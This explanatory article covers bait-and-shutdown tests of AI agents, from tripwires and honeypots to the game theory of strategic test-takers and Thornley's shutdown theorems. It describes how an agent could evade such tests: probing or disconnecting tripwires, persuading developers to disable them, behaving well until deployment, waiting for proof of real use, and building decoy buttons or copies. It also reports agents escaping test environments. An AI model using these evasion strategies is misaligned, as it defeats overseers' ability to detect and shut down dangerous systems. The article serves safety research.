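# Shutdown mechanisms that double as bait in tests of AI agents

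## What does it mean for a shutdown mechanism to be the bait in a test?

A shutdown mechanism is anything that ends an AI system's operation, such as a button, a script, a power cut, or an automatic device that acts when some condition holds. Developers want one in case a system turns out to be dangerous. They also want to find out beforehand whether it is dangerous, and one way is to put bait within its reach and watch what it does. Some researchers have proposed using a single object for both purposes. It looks to the system like a way to escape, but using it shuts the system down.

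The systems in question are agents. An agent takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal. Decision theorists describe the goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what its action will bring about, the theory has it compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the act makes it:

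EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the act with the largest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Saying that such an agent "wants" a network connection need only mean that its utility function assigns a higher number to having one. It doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

This is an idealization. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) notes that many other things shape the output of a language model that receives a goal in a prompt. But the idealization does yield definite conclusions about what an agent has reason to do, and one of them explains why people worry about off-switches. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the goal of fetching coffee fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so the goal itself gives the machine a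 reason to disable the switch, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. Russell thinks the same is true of almost any definite objective, including curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

### Tripwires and honeypots

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, combines the bait and the off-switch. Its ninth chapter divides ways of controlling a very capable AI into those that limit what the system can do and those that shape what it wants. Tripwires are in the first group. Bostrom defines a tripwire as a mechanism that "performs diagnostic tests on the system (possibly without its knowledge)" and shuts the system down if it detects signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study the recordings at leisure and change the code or the environment before restarting the system. If the problem is serious enough, they can abandon the project.

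Later writers have kept close to this. LessWrong's *Tripwire* (2024), an entry on a discussion site where much of this literature appears, has a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment and shuts the AI down automatically. (In AI policy the word has another meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of ability that activates an "if-then commitment", a developer's promise to take certain precautions if a model can do certain things. Nothing need switch off when a model crosses a tripwire of that sort.)

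Every tripwire needs a trigger, which detects a telltale event and starts the shutdown, and Bostrom lists several things a trigger might respond to. Detectors around a sealed-off AI could catch an attempt to communicate by radio or use forbidden computing resources. Frequent automated tests could pause a system whose skills improve faster than expected. More ambitiously, a monitor could scan a system's internal processes and stop the system when its representation of its own final values changes. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) separates "semantic" tripwires, which respond to the content of a system's thoughts or plans, from "technical" ones, which respond to things like self-modification that a monitor can detect without understanding the system's thoughts. It advises researchers to work on the technical kind, because nobody yet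 knows what algorithms a future general AI will use.

Unlike these mechanisms, which only react to misbehavior, a honeypot invites it. The term comes from computer security, where defenders set up a decoy that looks like a valuable part of a network and study whoever breaks in. Bostrom suggests placing honeypots around an AI "to create temptations for a malfunctioning AI to commit some easily observable violation". For example, if designers meant an AI to have no desire for internet access, they could install a fake Ethernet port, the socket for a network cable, and wire it to an automatic shutdown switch to see whether the AI tries to use it. In a table on the previous page, Bostrom calls this device the "Ethernet port of Eden", after the garden where the forbidden fruit was within easy reach.

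Honeypots and tripwires can be used separately. A honeypot could simply record who touched it, and a tripwire could be placed on a real exit. Bostrom's port combines the two, because using the bait triggers the shutdown.

Bostrom gives the port only a sentence or two and does not discuss what an AI that suspected the trick would do. But the chapter does distinguish tripwires from incentive methods, which make cooperation in the AI's interest. Bostrom says that tripwires do not depend on the system knowing the consequences of forbidden acts. That is true of the fake port as long as the AI believes it is real. Once the AI suspects a trap, the port also works as a threat, and the designers are running an incentive scheme even if they did not intend to. Many of the difficulties with baited shutdown arise from this change.

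Bostrom thinks tripwires may help during development, but that it would be hard to be confident that a full superintelligence could not subvert any tripwire people devised. He also warns that even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers simply switch the system back on, or make a token change so that the tripwire does not trigger again. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers who think they are seeing false alarms will ignore or disable the tripwires. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that such methods seem to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely.

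### Why one object might do both jobs

The main advantage is speed. With an ordinary alarm, there can be a long gap between noticing misconduct and stopping it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company on June 27, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Under the company's overhauled procedure, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Bostrom's port already shuts down the agent automatically for one narrow kind of misconduct. The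 attempt to connect ends the run, so the agent has almost no time to do anything else or to cover its tracks.

Bostrom made the general case for automatic shutdown mechanisms with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading made the US stock market plunge suddenly. In a passage that Eden (2026) quotes in *Book Review*, Bostrom points out that automation also helped to end the crash. A rule automatically suspended trading, and somebody had installed it because they foresaw that prices might move too fast for people to respond.

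An automatic trigger also avoids relying on a person to shut the AI down. Conitzer observes that people may have trouble judging whether an AI needs shutting down, and that even if they judge correctly, they may be tempted to keep enjoying what it produces. But Grace quotes Brian Clegg, a reviewer of Bostrom's book, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simply pulling the plug by hand, if necessary at the power station. Today's large systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," according to Axios' report on kill switches. In a test on one sealed-off machine, a person could still cut the power, but an automatic trigger would save time and wouldn't depend on anyone being awake, well informed or willing to act.

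A port that no legitimate task requires is also much easier to monitor than an agent's behavior in general, since any use of it breaks the rules. General monitoring is hard. In a test by Anthropic that the same Axios report describes, AI monitors faced 40 simulated attacks ten times each. They missed half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. Watching the port does nothing, however, about an agent that misbehaves somewhere else. Stopping the run when the agent uses the port also sets the agent back. Babcock and colleagues make this point about detecting break-ins generally: a failed attempt has a serious downside for the AI, which loses the progress it has made toward getting out.

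### Three designs

Test designers can put an off-switch within an agent's reach for quite different purposes, and it matters a great deal which purpose they have.

Bostrom's port tempts the agent with network access, which its instructions forbid. The prize is unrelated to shutdown, but taking it ends the run. The developers may announce this consequence beforehand or leave it as a surprise. They hope to learn about the agent's aims by seeing whether it will break this rule for this prize.

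When a shutdown button is placed behind a barrier, the bait is shutdown itself. This design suits an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) and later work by Conitzer explore this idea. The developers put the button where only an agent with some worrying ability could reach it, so if the agent presses it, they learn that it has that ability. Pressing the button doesn't break a rule, because they built the agent to do so.

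In the remaining design, the developers leave a working off-switch where the agent can interfere with it, for instance in a script the agent can edit. A person or a timer is going to use the switch. As in Russell's coffee example, all the agent gains by interfering is the chance to finish the job. Several groups have run experiments of this kind on language models.

So acts that look alike can have opposite results. An agent that goes through the forbidden port or presses the button behind the barrier causes its own shutdown, while an agent that edits the script prevents it. A log entry showing that an agent "touched the shutdown mechanism" is almost useless unless the reader knows what the mechanism was for and what the agent stood to gain.

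### The port, with numbers

Bostrom gives no payoffs for the fake port, but some made-up ones will make the later arguments much easier to check. Suppose an agent is working on a task on a sealed-off computer, and its developers have told it not to use the computer's network port. Leaving the port alone and carrying on with the task is worth 10 to the agent. A real connection is worth 100, perhaps because outside resources would let the agent pursue its goal on a far larger scale. Shutdown is worth 0. The agent doesn't know whether the port is real, and it assigns probability *p* to the port being bait.

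| | The port is bait (probability *p*) | The port is real (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the port alone | 10 | 10 |
| The agent uses the port | 0 (shutdown) | 100 (connection) |

These are the agent's utilities, not the developers'. The developers would presumably regard a shutdown here as a success and a real connection as a disaster. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each would not change the agent's choices.

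The entry of 100 belongs to an agent that has already gone wrong. Bostrom's designers were trying to build an AI with no interest in the internet, and its entry would be 10 or lower. They run the test because they can't see the entry.

*p* measures how strongly the agent suspects that the port is bait, which the developers already know it is. *p* is close to 1 if they announce this and the agent believes them, and may be close to 0 if they have hidden the trap well. Anything the agent knows about its situation can raise or lower *p*. For example, an unguarded port looks suspicious on a machine that has no reason to be online, and an agent that has read about honeypots may expect one even without such a clue.

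The table lists only two options for the agent, but a capable agent may find others. Its possible reactions fall into three categories: avoiding the bait, manipulating the test, and seeking the shutdown.

An agent avoids the bait by leaving the port alone. Developers will be glad to see this, but the agent may have no interest in the network, or it may want a connection and think the port is probably a trap.

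Manipulation covers anything that changes the odds or the consequences in the table. The agent might probe the port to find out whether it is live, or cut the link between the port and the shutdown switch. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AI with full control over its own hardware might similarly bypass or remove its tripwires. They recommend internal security boundaries to stop the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning the details of which ones exist. The agent could instead try to persuade a developer that the task requires network access or that the trigger is faulty. Developers may readily switch off a tripwire that seems to raise false alarms, so the agent might never have to touch the mechanism.

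An agent that seeks the bait triggers the shutdown on purpose. The agent in the port example has no reason to do this, because shutdown is worth 0 to it, the lowest value in the table. But if shutdown were worth 50 and continuing the task were still worth 10, the agent would go through a port it knew was bait. The button behind a barrier depends on preferences like these. In a forbidden-port test, developers would mistake an agent with these preferences for one trying to escape, when it was only trying to be shut down.

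## If the agent leaves the bait alone, what has the test shown?

An agent may leave the forbidden port alone out of indifference or out of suspicion, and the payoffs in the port example show how much suspicion it takes. With 100 for a real connection and 0 for a shutdown,

EU(use the port) = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × 0 = 100(1 − *p*)

The agent uses the port when the expected value of doing so is greater than 10, the value of leaving it alone. This happens when *p* is below 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, the agent thinks the port is probably a trap but still expects 20 from trying it, so it uses the port. At *p* = 0.95, it expects only 5, so it carries on with its task and passes the test.

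An agent with the aims its designers intended also passes, even if it is certain the port is real, and the log looks the same in both cases.

More generally, if a connection is worth *V* to the agent, the agent has no reason to use the port as long as *V* is at most 10/(1 − *p*). Developers who knew *p* could therefore treat a pass as a ceiling on how much the agent wants the connection. The ceiling is 20 when *p* is 0.5 and 1,000 when *p* is 0.99, so a very suspicious agent could want the connection enormously and still pass. Unfortunately *p* is a fact about the agent's beliefs, and the developers have about as much trouble observing those as they have observing its aims. (With language models there is a further possibility, which *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises: a model may pick up cues that it is in a test and put on a show of compliance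 for the researchers.)

### Why an agent might wait

So far the port has been the agent's only chance of a connection. But developers usually test an agent to decide whether to release it, and an agent that knows this has an extra reason to behave. Bostrom calls the resulting danger the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is too strong for people to stop. He argues that "behaving nicely while in the box" serves the goals of friendly and unfriendly AIs alike, because that is how either kind gets out (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2021, *Treacherous turns in the wild*). *Treacherous Turn*, a short explanation on the Alignment Forum, says that an agent past a certain level of ability can resist its operators' attempts to switch it off, and that before then it may want to seem friendly.

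To include this in the port example, suppose that passing the test leads to release, and that the agent thinks it has an even chance of finding a real connection afterwards. Leaving the port alone is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so the agent uses the port only if *p* is below 0.45. An agent that thought a trap and a real port equally likely would have used the port before. It now declines, although it is no more suspicious and wants the connection just as much.

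Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, analyze a longer test that also ends with a shutdown. (Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability.) Their agent works through a series of tasks and likes dangerous actions, so its reward on each task equals the danger score that the evaluators give it. If its total score reaches a threshold, the evaluators terminate it and it forfeits everything it has gained. If it survives, it gets *T*′ further steps without supervision. At any point in the test, the value of its best plan is

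expected reward from the rest of the test + P(survival) × *T*′ × *μ*

where *μ* is the average reward from its favorite, most dangerous action. A longer period without supervision makes survival worth more. Under some conditions on the payoffs, the authors prove that as *T*′ grows, the agent prefers the action most likely to keep it alive over a wider range of danger scores.

They also computed the best strategy for a test of 50 tasks, in which the agent's favorite action scored 78.4 points on average and its safest action 2.4. With a lenient threshold of 1,000 points, the agent took its favorite action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched to the safest action sooner and used it more. Bostrom's port is stricter still, because an agent of this kind could not misbehave even once without ending the run.

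### How much should a pass change the developers' minds?

A pass can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its size. Suppose the developers start out thinking there is a probability of 0.2 that their agent is misaligned, meaning that it has aims they did not intend. Suppose also that aligned agents always leave the port alone, and that misaligned ones do so with probability *d*. Then

P(misaligned | pass) = 0.2*d* / (0.2*d* + 0.8)

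It may be easier to picture 1,000 agents, of which 200 are misaligned.

| Share of misaligned agents that decline | Agents the test catches | Agents that pass | Probability that a passing agent is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 10 | 990 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

If half of misaligned agents decline the bait, a pass nearly halves the developers' estimate of the chance that the agent is misaligned. If 95% decline, a pass lowers the estimate by about one percentage point, which would hardly justify releasing an agent they were unwilling to release before the test.

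Catching an agent looks much more informative, since the table assumes that only misaligned agents use the port. If 1% of aligned agents also used it, by mistake or because of a bug, the test in the 95% row would catch 10 misaligned agents and 8 aligned ones. Just over half of the agents that failed would then be misaligned.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument threatens to make such evidence worthless. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares it to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Critics of theism argue that because some suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that this inference fails because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is benevolent from its seeming benevolence in tests, because a mind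 much cleverer than ours may have plans we can't detect. Danaher worries that if no amount of good behavior could count in an AI's favor, the consequences for our other beliefs and practices might be severe. He suggests that this might either refute the argument or give people a further reason to join the pessimists.

The table suggests that the possibility of a treacherous turn makes a pass worthless only in the bottom row, where every misaligned agent is both able and inclined to see through the test. Developers testing weaker agents can reasonably think that one of the middle rows applies, but they need a reason other than the agents' good behavior, which does not show which row they are in.

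### Running the test again

Whether repeating a weak test makes it more informative depends on why misaligned agents decline half the time. If each of them has an independent 50% chance of declining each time, ten tests will catch nearly all of them, and an agent that passes all ten has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being misaligned. But if half of the misaligned agents always assign *p* a value above 0.9 and the others always assign it a lower one, the first test catches the incautious half, and the remaining 100 decline in every test. The probability that an agent that passes all ten tests is misaligned is then 0.11, the same as after one test.

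Shutting down the agents that take the bait leaves all the aligned agents, along with any misaligned ones wary enough to avoid it. Those misaligned agents are presumably also the hardest to catch by other means.

Developers can produce the same effect with a single project if they shut down each version that fails, change something and test the next. If their changes don't alter the agent's aims but happen to make some versions warier than others, they will eventually get a version that passes and is as misaligned as the first. Bostrom's warning about token changes applies even to developers who believe they have fixed the problem.

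Something close to this has happened without a clever agent. Muehlhauser retells a story about Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to stop mutations from speeding up their replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognize these inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

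Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the ordinary one. That helped, but organisms evolved to skip, some of the time, the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and its descendants could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring organisms in their ordinary environment instead of relying on a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

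These organisms had no beliefs about testers and no plans to deceive them. Deleting the ones that showed the unwanted trait during the test was enough to favor those that showed it only outside the test. Training and retesting an AI could favor the same pattern without the AI ever reasoning about *p*.

### Making the agent too impatient to wait

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen proposed a honeypot test that tries to remove the agent's reasons for waiting. The test was meant to check an impact measure, a rule that scores how much an agent changes the world so that designers can discourage large changes. Trying an untested impact measure on a powerful agent is dangerous because, if the measure fails, the designers may not get another chance.

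Cohen's agent is myopic: it cares only about the reward it will receive in the next *k* time steps. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers add one enormous prize, *R*, for something that would require a huge impact. Cohen's example is blowing up the moon. Reward counts only while measured impact stays below 1. If the measure works, the agent cannot collect the prize and has no reason to try. If the measure is faulty, the agent may find a way to blow up the moon while keeping its measured impact low. A plan that succeeds with probability *s* has an expected reward of *s* × *R*, compared with at most 1 from an ordinary step, so the agent makes its attempt as soon as *s* exceeds 1/*R*. (If the attempt used up all *k* steps, the threshold would be *k*/*R*, which is still tiny when *R* is large enough.)

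If *R* is a million, the agent will try a plan with little more than a one-in-a-million chance of success. Such a plan will almost certainly fail, and the designers should be able to notice and stop it. A farsighted agent would wait for a better plan, but the myopic one cannot benefit from anything that happens after its *k* steps.

The same trick would work on the port if the developers could choose how much the agent valued a connection. An agent that valued one at 1,000,000 would use the port unless *p* were at least 0.99999. But Cohen's designers write *R* into the agent's reward, whereas developers using the port are trying to discover a value they can't see or set. They could make the port appear to lead to something more attractive, though a huge, unguarded opening might look more like a trap.

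Cohen's proposal depends on the agent's ability improving gradually. If its best plan's chance of success jumped from one in a million to 90%, the first attempt might well succeed. Cohen thought such a jump unlikely even without special precautions, and suggested making it less likely still by limiting how much the agent can observe, and therefore learn, in each step.

Critics replied that it is hard to define a reward for blowing up the moon rather than for observing that it has blown up. For many agents the best plan would be to fake the observation quietly for *k* steps. That might have very little impact, so even a perfect impact measure would allow it. The designers would then see no attempt to blow up the moon, whether or not the measure worked. Critics also doubted that the result would generalize. The test shows only what an agent with an unusual decision rule does in one artificial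 situation, not how it would behave if its options were real or why it left a particular plan alone.

The objection that results may not carry over to other agents seems the more serious for baited tests in general. Myopia makes an agent easier to catch because it removes the motive for a treacherous turn, but developers most want to test agents that plan ahead. There is at least an argument for testing these agents early, because an AI has to think of misbehaving before it can suspect a trap, and there may be a period when it has had only the first thought. Cohen was pessimistic on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024, saying that keeping ever more advanced agents safe by tricking them "might work until it doesn't". Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the best current agents, but these would have no bearing on an agent that recognized the test.

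### Games against a strategic test-taker

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should assume from the start that the system may understand its situation and reason about the test. They use game theory to show how much this assumption can change what a pass means.

In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. The company will run 1,000 tests. If it sees no sabotage, it will deploy the assistant, which customers will then use 10,000 times. In each test and each use, the assistant can either write secure code or defect by writing code with a vulnerability. An aligned assistant always writes secure code.

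Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of defecting in each test. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without defecting is 0.99 to the power 1,000, so a clean record brings the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000, which is low enough to satisfy many people.

Now let the misaligned assistant choose how often to defect. Assume that the tests are so realistic that it cannot tell them from real use, and that it remembers nothing from one occasion to the next. All it can do is pick a probability *q* of defecting and stick to it everywhere. It gains 1 for each vulnerability it plants after deployment, and nothing from secure code or from staying undeployed. It therefore maximizes

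(1 − *q*)^1,000 × 10,000*q*

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities it can then expect to plant. At *q* = 1% the assistant would expect 100 vulnerabilities if deployed, but the company would almost certainly catch it first, and the product is about 0.004. At *q* = 0.01% it would usually pass, but would plant only one, for a product of about 0.9. The best choice is *q* = 1/1,001, where the product is about 3.7. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes it plants about 10 vulnerabilities.

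By Bayes' rule, a clean record now leaves the probability of misalignment at about 27%. The company ran the same 1,000 tests with the same perfect results, and the only difference is that the assistant chose its own rate of defection. The tests still accomplished a good deal, because they had a 63% chance of exposing a misaligned assistant and limited one that passed to 10 defections in 10,000 uses.

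The result is sensitive to how much the assistant gains from behaving well. If writing secure code after deployment is worth even a tenth as much to it as planting a vulnerability (the same ratio as the 10 and 100 in the port example), its best choice of *q* is zero, and it never defects. The company would then see perfect behavior in every test and every use from an assistant that would plant vulnerabilities as soon as it could be sure it was not in a test.

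Kovařík and colleagues then relax the assumption that the assistant can't recognize tests. If it always can, it behaves during the tests and defects afterwards, so a pass is uninformative. They compare this with the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The assistant might instead find most occasions ambiguous but sometimes see proof that it is in real use. If such proof is common enough, its best strategy may be to behave whenever there is any doubt and wait for what they call a "green flag". Running more tests is then useless, because the assistant never defects in any of them. Similarly, an agent facing Bostrom's port could ignore every port until it saw one deliver something that its developers could not have faked.

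If the giveaways are in the tests, an assistant that sees none can conclude that it is probably in real use and defect, when sometimes it is still in a test. This suggests that developers should worry about what an agent might see only in real use at least as much as about making tests look real.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) similarly concludes in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that more testing alone cannot distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only under observation, as long as some cue separates tests from deployment. Santos-Grueiro trained language models to rely less on such cues. This reduced the bad behavior that depended on them, but the effects varied between models, and the method can't guarantee that none of that behavior remains. Santos-Grueiro recommends examining a model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

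Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their numbers literally. In the basic game, for instance, the company recognizes every vulnerability it sees. If the assistant can also plant flaws that look like secure code, it never has a reason to behave properly, and no number of tests will expose those flaws.

### Should developers tell the agent about the bait?

The games also help testers decide whether to hide or announce that the port is a trap. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), an earlier analysis that Kovařík and colleagues build on, separates two benefits of testing: screening, which gets misaligned agents to reveal themselves, and disciplining, which gets them to behave well.

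Announcing the trap deters practically every misaligned agent that believes the announcement. When the agent then leaves the port alone, the developers are in the bottom row of the table and still think there is a 0.2 chance that it is misaligned. A well-hidden trap keeps *p* low, so it is much better at detecting misaligned agents, but it does nothing to discourage an agent from using a real exit.

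The developers could deter some misaligned agents and catch most of the others by announcing that 95 of every 100 ports are bait without revealing which. An agent that cannot tell the ports apart assigns *p* = 0.95 to each one being bait. If the agent is moderately misaligned and a connection is worth 100 to it, it expects only 5 from trying a port, so it leaves them all alone, including the five real ones. If it is extremely misaligned and a connection is worth 1,000 to it, it expects 50, so it tries one, and 95% of the time the attempt shuts it down. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the agent would do the other 5% of the time, when the port is real.

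An announcement works only if the agent expects the developers to act on it. In a model by Chen and colleagues, developers can keep an agent that remembers its past tests uncertain by randomizing how many tests it will face. This works about as well as erasing the agent's memory if the developers can commit to the plan in advance, but otherwise the tests are useless. A misaligned agent waits until the last occasion that could follow the tests, when it knows that it has been released, and misbehaves then. A clean record therefore doesn't change the developers' estimate of whether the agent is misaligned, and they will release it only if they would have released it untested.

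A port connected to an automatic switch partly solves this problem, because nobody has to decide to carry out the threat. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a follow-up to the paper by Kovařík and colleagues, argues more generally that testing is much less useful alone than combined with commitments, penalties and similar tools. But the switch commits the developers only to ending the run. If the agent expects them to restart it an hour later, being shut down is worth more than 0 to it, and the announcement deters it less. If being shut down is worth 6, for example, the agent would use a port it thought 95% likely to be bait, since 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 100 = 10.7.

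Hidden bait becomes less effective as agents learn to recognize it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that current systems train on a large fraction of the internet and may recognize any published test. Developers who want to keep using a secret port would have to keep its design, and any accounts of agents caught using it, out of the training data of every later model.

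## Why do ordinary preferences push an agent to prevent or cause its own shutdown?

An agent may leave a forbidden port alone only because it dislikes the shutdown that using the port would trigger. The same dislike can give it a reason to interfere with an off-switch even when there is no prize for doing so. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about agents in this position. They suggest that useful agents will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even if they must give something up to do so.

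### The first theorem

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that believes it can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press.

Suppose the agent thinks a press has probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent one, and 0.9 if it presses the button itself. Running on is worth 10 to it, as in the port example. Shutdown is worth 4 this time, perhaps because the agent has already finished part of its task. Then

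EU(leave) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

EU(prevent) = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

EU(cause) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

The agent tries to prevent the press. Changing the value of shutdown changes the answer:

| | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 9.4 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Leave | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Cause | 4.6 | 10 | 11.8 |

When shutdown is worth 12, the agent presses the button. Leaving the button alone is never better than both pressing it and preventing the press, and it ties with them only when shutdown and running on are worth the same. When shutdown is worth 9.99, the agent still prevents the press, although it gains only 0.004.

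Thornley reaches this conclusion without supposing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The proof needs six weaker assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what else happens.
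- If two outcomes are equally good, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y, to a lower one.

Any agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause it if it prefers to be shut down. To be sure that an agent will do neither, designers have to make it violate at least one condition. Most of the conditions are unpromising ones to violate. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead wouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, but it's hard to see how it would be useful.

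### Why useful agents are rarely neutral

The second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that is always exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run. The theorem applies to agents with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, any improvement to X, however small, makes it prefer X.

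Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. To be any good at its job, it should prefer five facts to four, four to three, and so on down to zero, in both short and long runs. That gives six short runs and six long ones, or 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a reason to influence when shutdown comes. An agent that distinguished between fewer outcomes would have fewer such reasons, but it would be worse at finding facts.

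(Designers could instead force equality by paying the agent, in utility, whatever shutdown would cost it. Thornley notes that this breaks the first of the six assumptions.)

### Paying to interfere

Interference usually takes time and effort, which the first theorem ignores. In the example above, the agent gains 2.4 by preventing the press instead of leaving the button alone, so it would still interfere if the time and effort reduced that gain by less than 2.4. The third theorem links an agent's patience, its willingness to give up results now for better ones later, to how much it will sacrifice to interfere.

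Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, which doesn't require extreme patience. Suppose also that it will be shut down at the second step unless it spends the whole first step preventing this. It can discover 50 facts and then be shut down, or discover none in the first step and 101 in the second. It prefers the 101, so it gives up the 50 facts to prevent shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more facts in the first step.

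Cohen's myopic agent was easier to catch because it was unable to wait, and Thornley thinks impatience might help here too. But an impatient agent is a worse planner, and even a minimally patient one will sometimes accept a loss to interfere. Designers would have to ensure that interfering always brings a greater loss than the agent will accept.

They could also try to make the third assumption false by training the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley worries that the agent may learn only not to block a person's access to the button. It could still build a decoy button, mislead the person with bad arguments, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Thornley also worries that the aversion may be too weak. Suppose training makes interference count as a loss of 3. Preventing the press is then worth 6.4, less than the 7 from leaving the button alone, so the agent doesn't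 interfere. But its gain from prevention, before subtracting that loss, is 0.4 times the difference between the values of running on and shutdown, so the aversion fails once running on is worth more than 11.5. An agent that was safe in training could therefore start interfering after release if it found a slightly better opportunity.

### What a reachable switch measures

If the theorems are right, a test that leaves a shutdown script where the agent can edit it measures which side of equality the agent is on at that moment, and whether the difference is large enough to outweigh the cost of interfering and any aversion to it. (The agent must also notice the switch and not suspect a trap.)

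Whether an agent prevents its shutdown, causes it or does neither can change while its aims stay the same. Suppose an agent has just finished its task, so that running on and shutdown are both worth 4. It has nothing to gain from editing the shutdown script, so it passes the test. If its developers then give it a new task that makes running on worth 10, it would edit the script and fail. An agent that values shutdown at 12 and running on at 10 presses its own shutdown button, which might reassure people who fear resistance. But if a more attractive task raises the value of running on to 13, the agent will try to prevent the press instead.

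Developers would learn more by varying how much the agent stands to lose than by repeating the test under identical conditions. For example, they could announce the shutdown at different stages of a task or give the agent larger tasks. The point where it starts to interfere with the shutdown would give them a rough idea of how strong its aversion is, but only if it isn't performing for the testers.

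### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up complete preferences. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a violinist is usually still torn after the hospital adds $100 to its salary offer. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make them choose the hospital. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists after such a small improvement a preferential gap, and proposes to build one into AI agents.

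*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. The agent may prefer one run to another that lasts equally long, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. The paper defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

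Proponents of POST argue that a real agent almost never chooses between runs of known length, since each of its options leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. They argue that under further plausible conditions a POST agent will be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. This is their reply to the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown at random.

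In the numerical example, suppose that interfering to prevent the press lowers the value of each outcome by 1, from 10 to 9 if the agent keeps running and from 4 to 3 if it is shut down. An ordinary agent still interferes, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 is more than 7. A neutral agent compares 9 with 10 and 3 with 4, and leaves the button alone because interference is worse in both cases. If interference didn't lower these values, neutrality wouldn't determine whether the agent interferes. The proposal therefore relies on resistance always lowering them at least a little.

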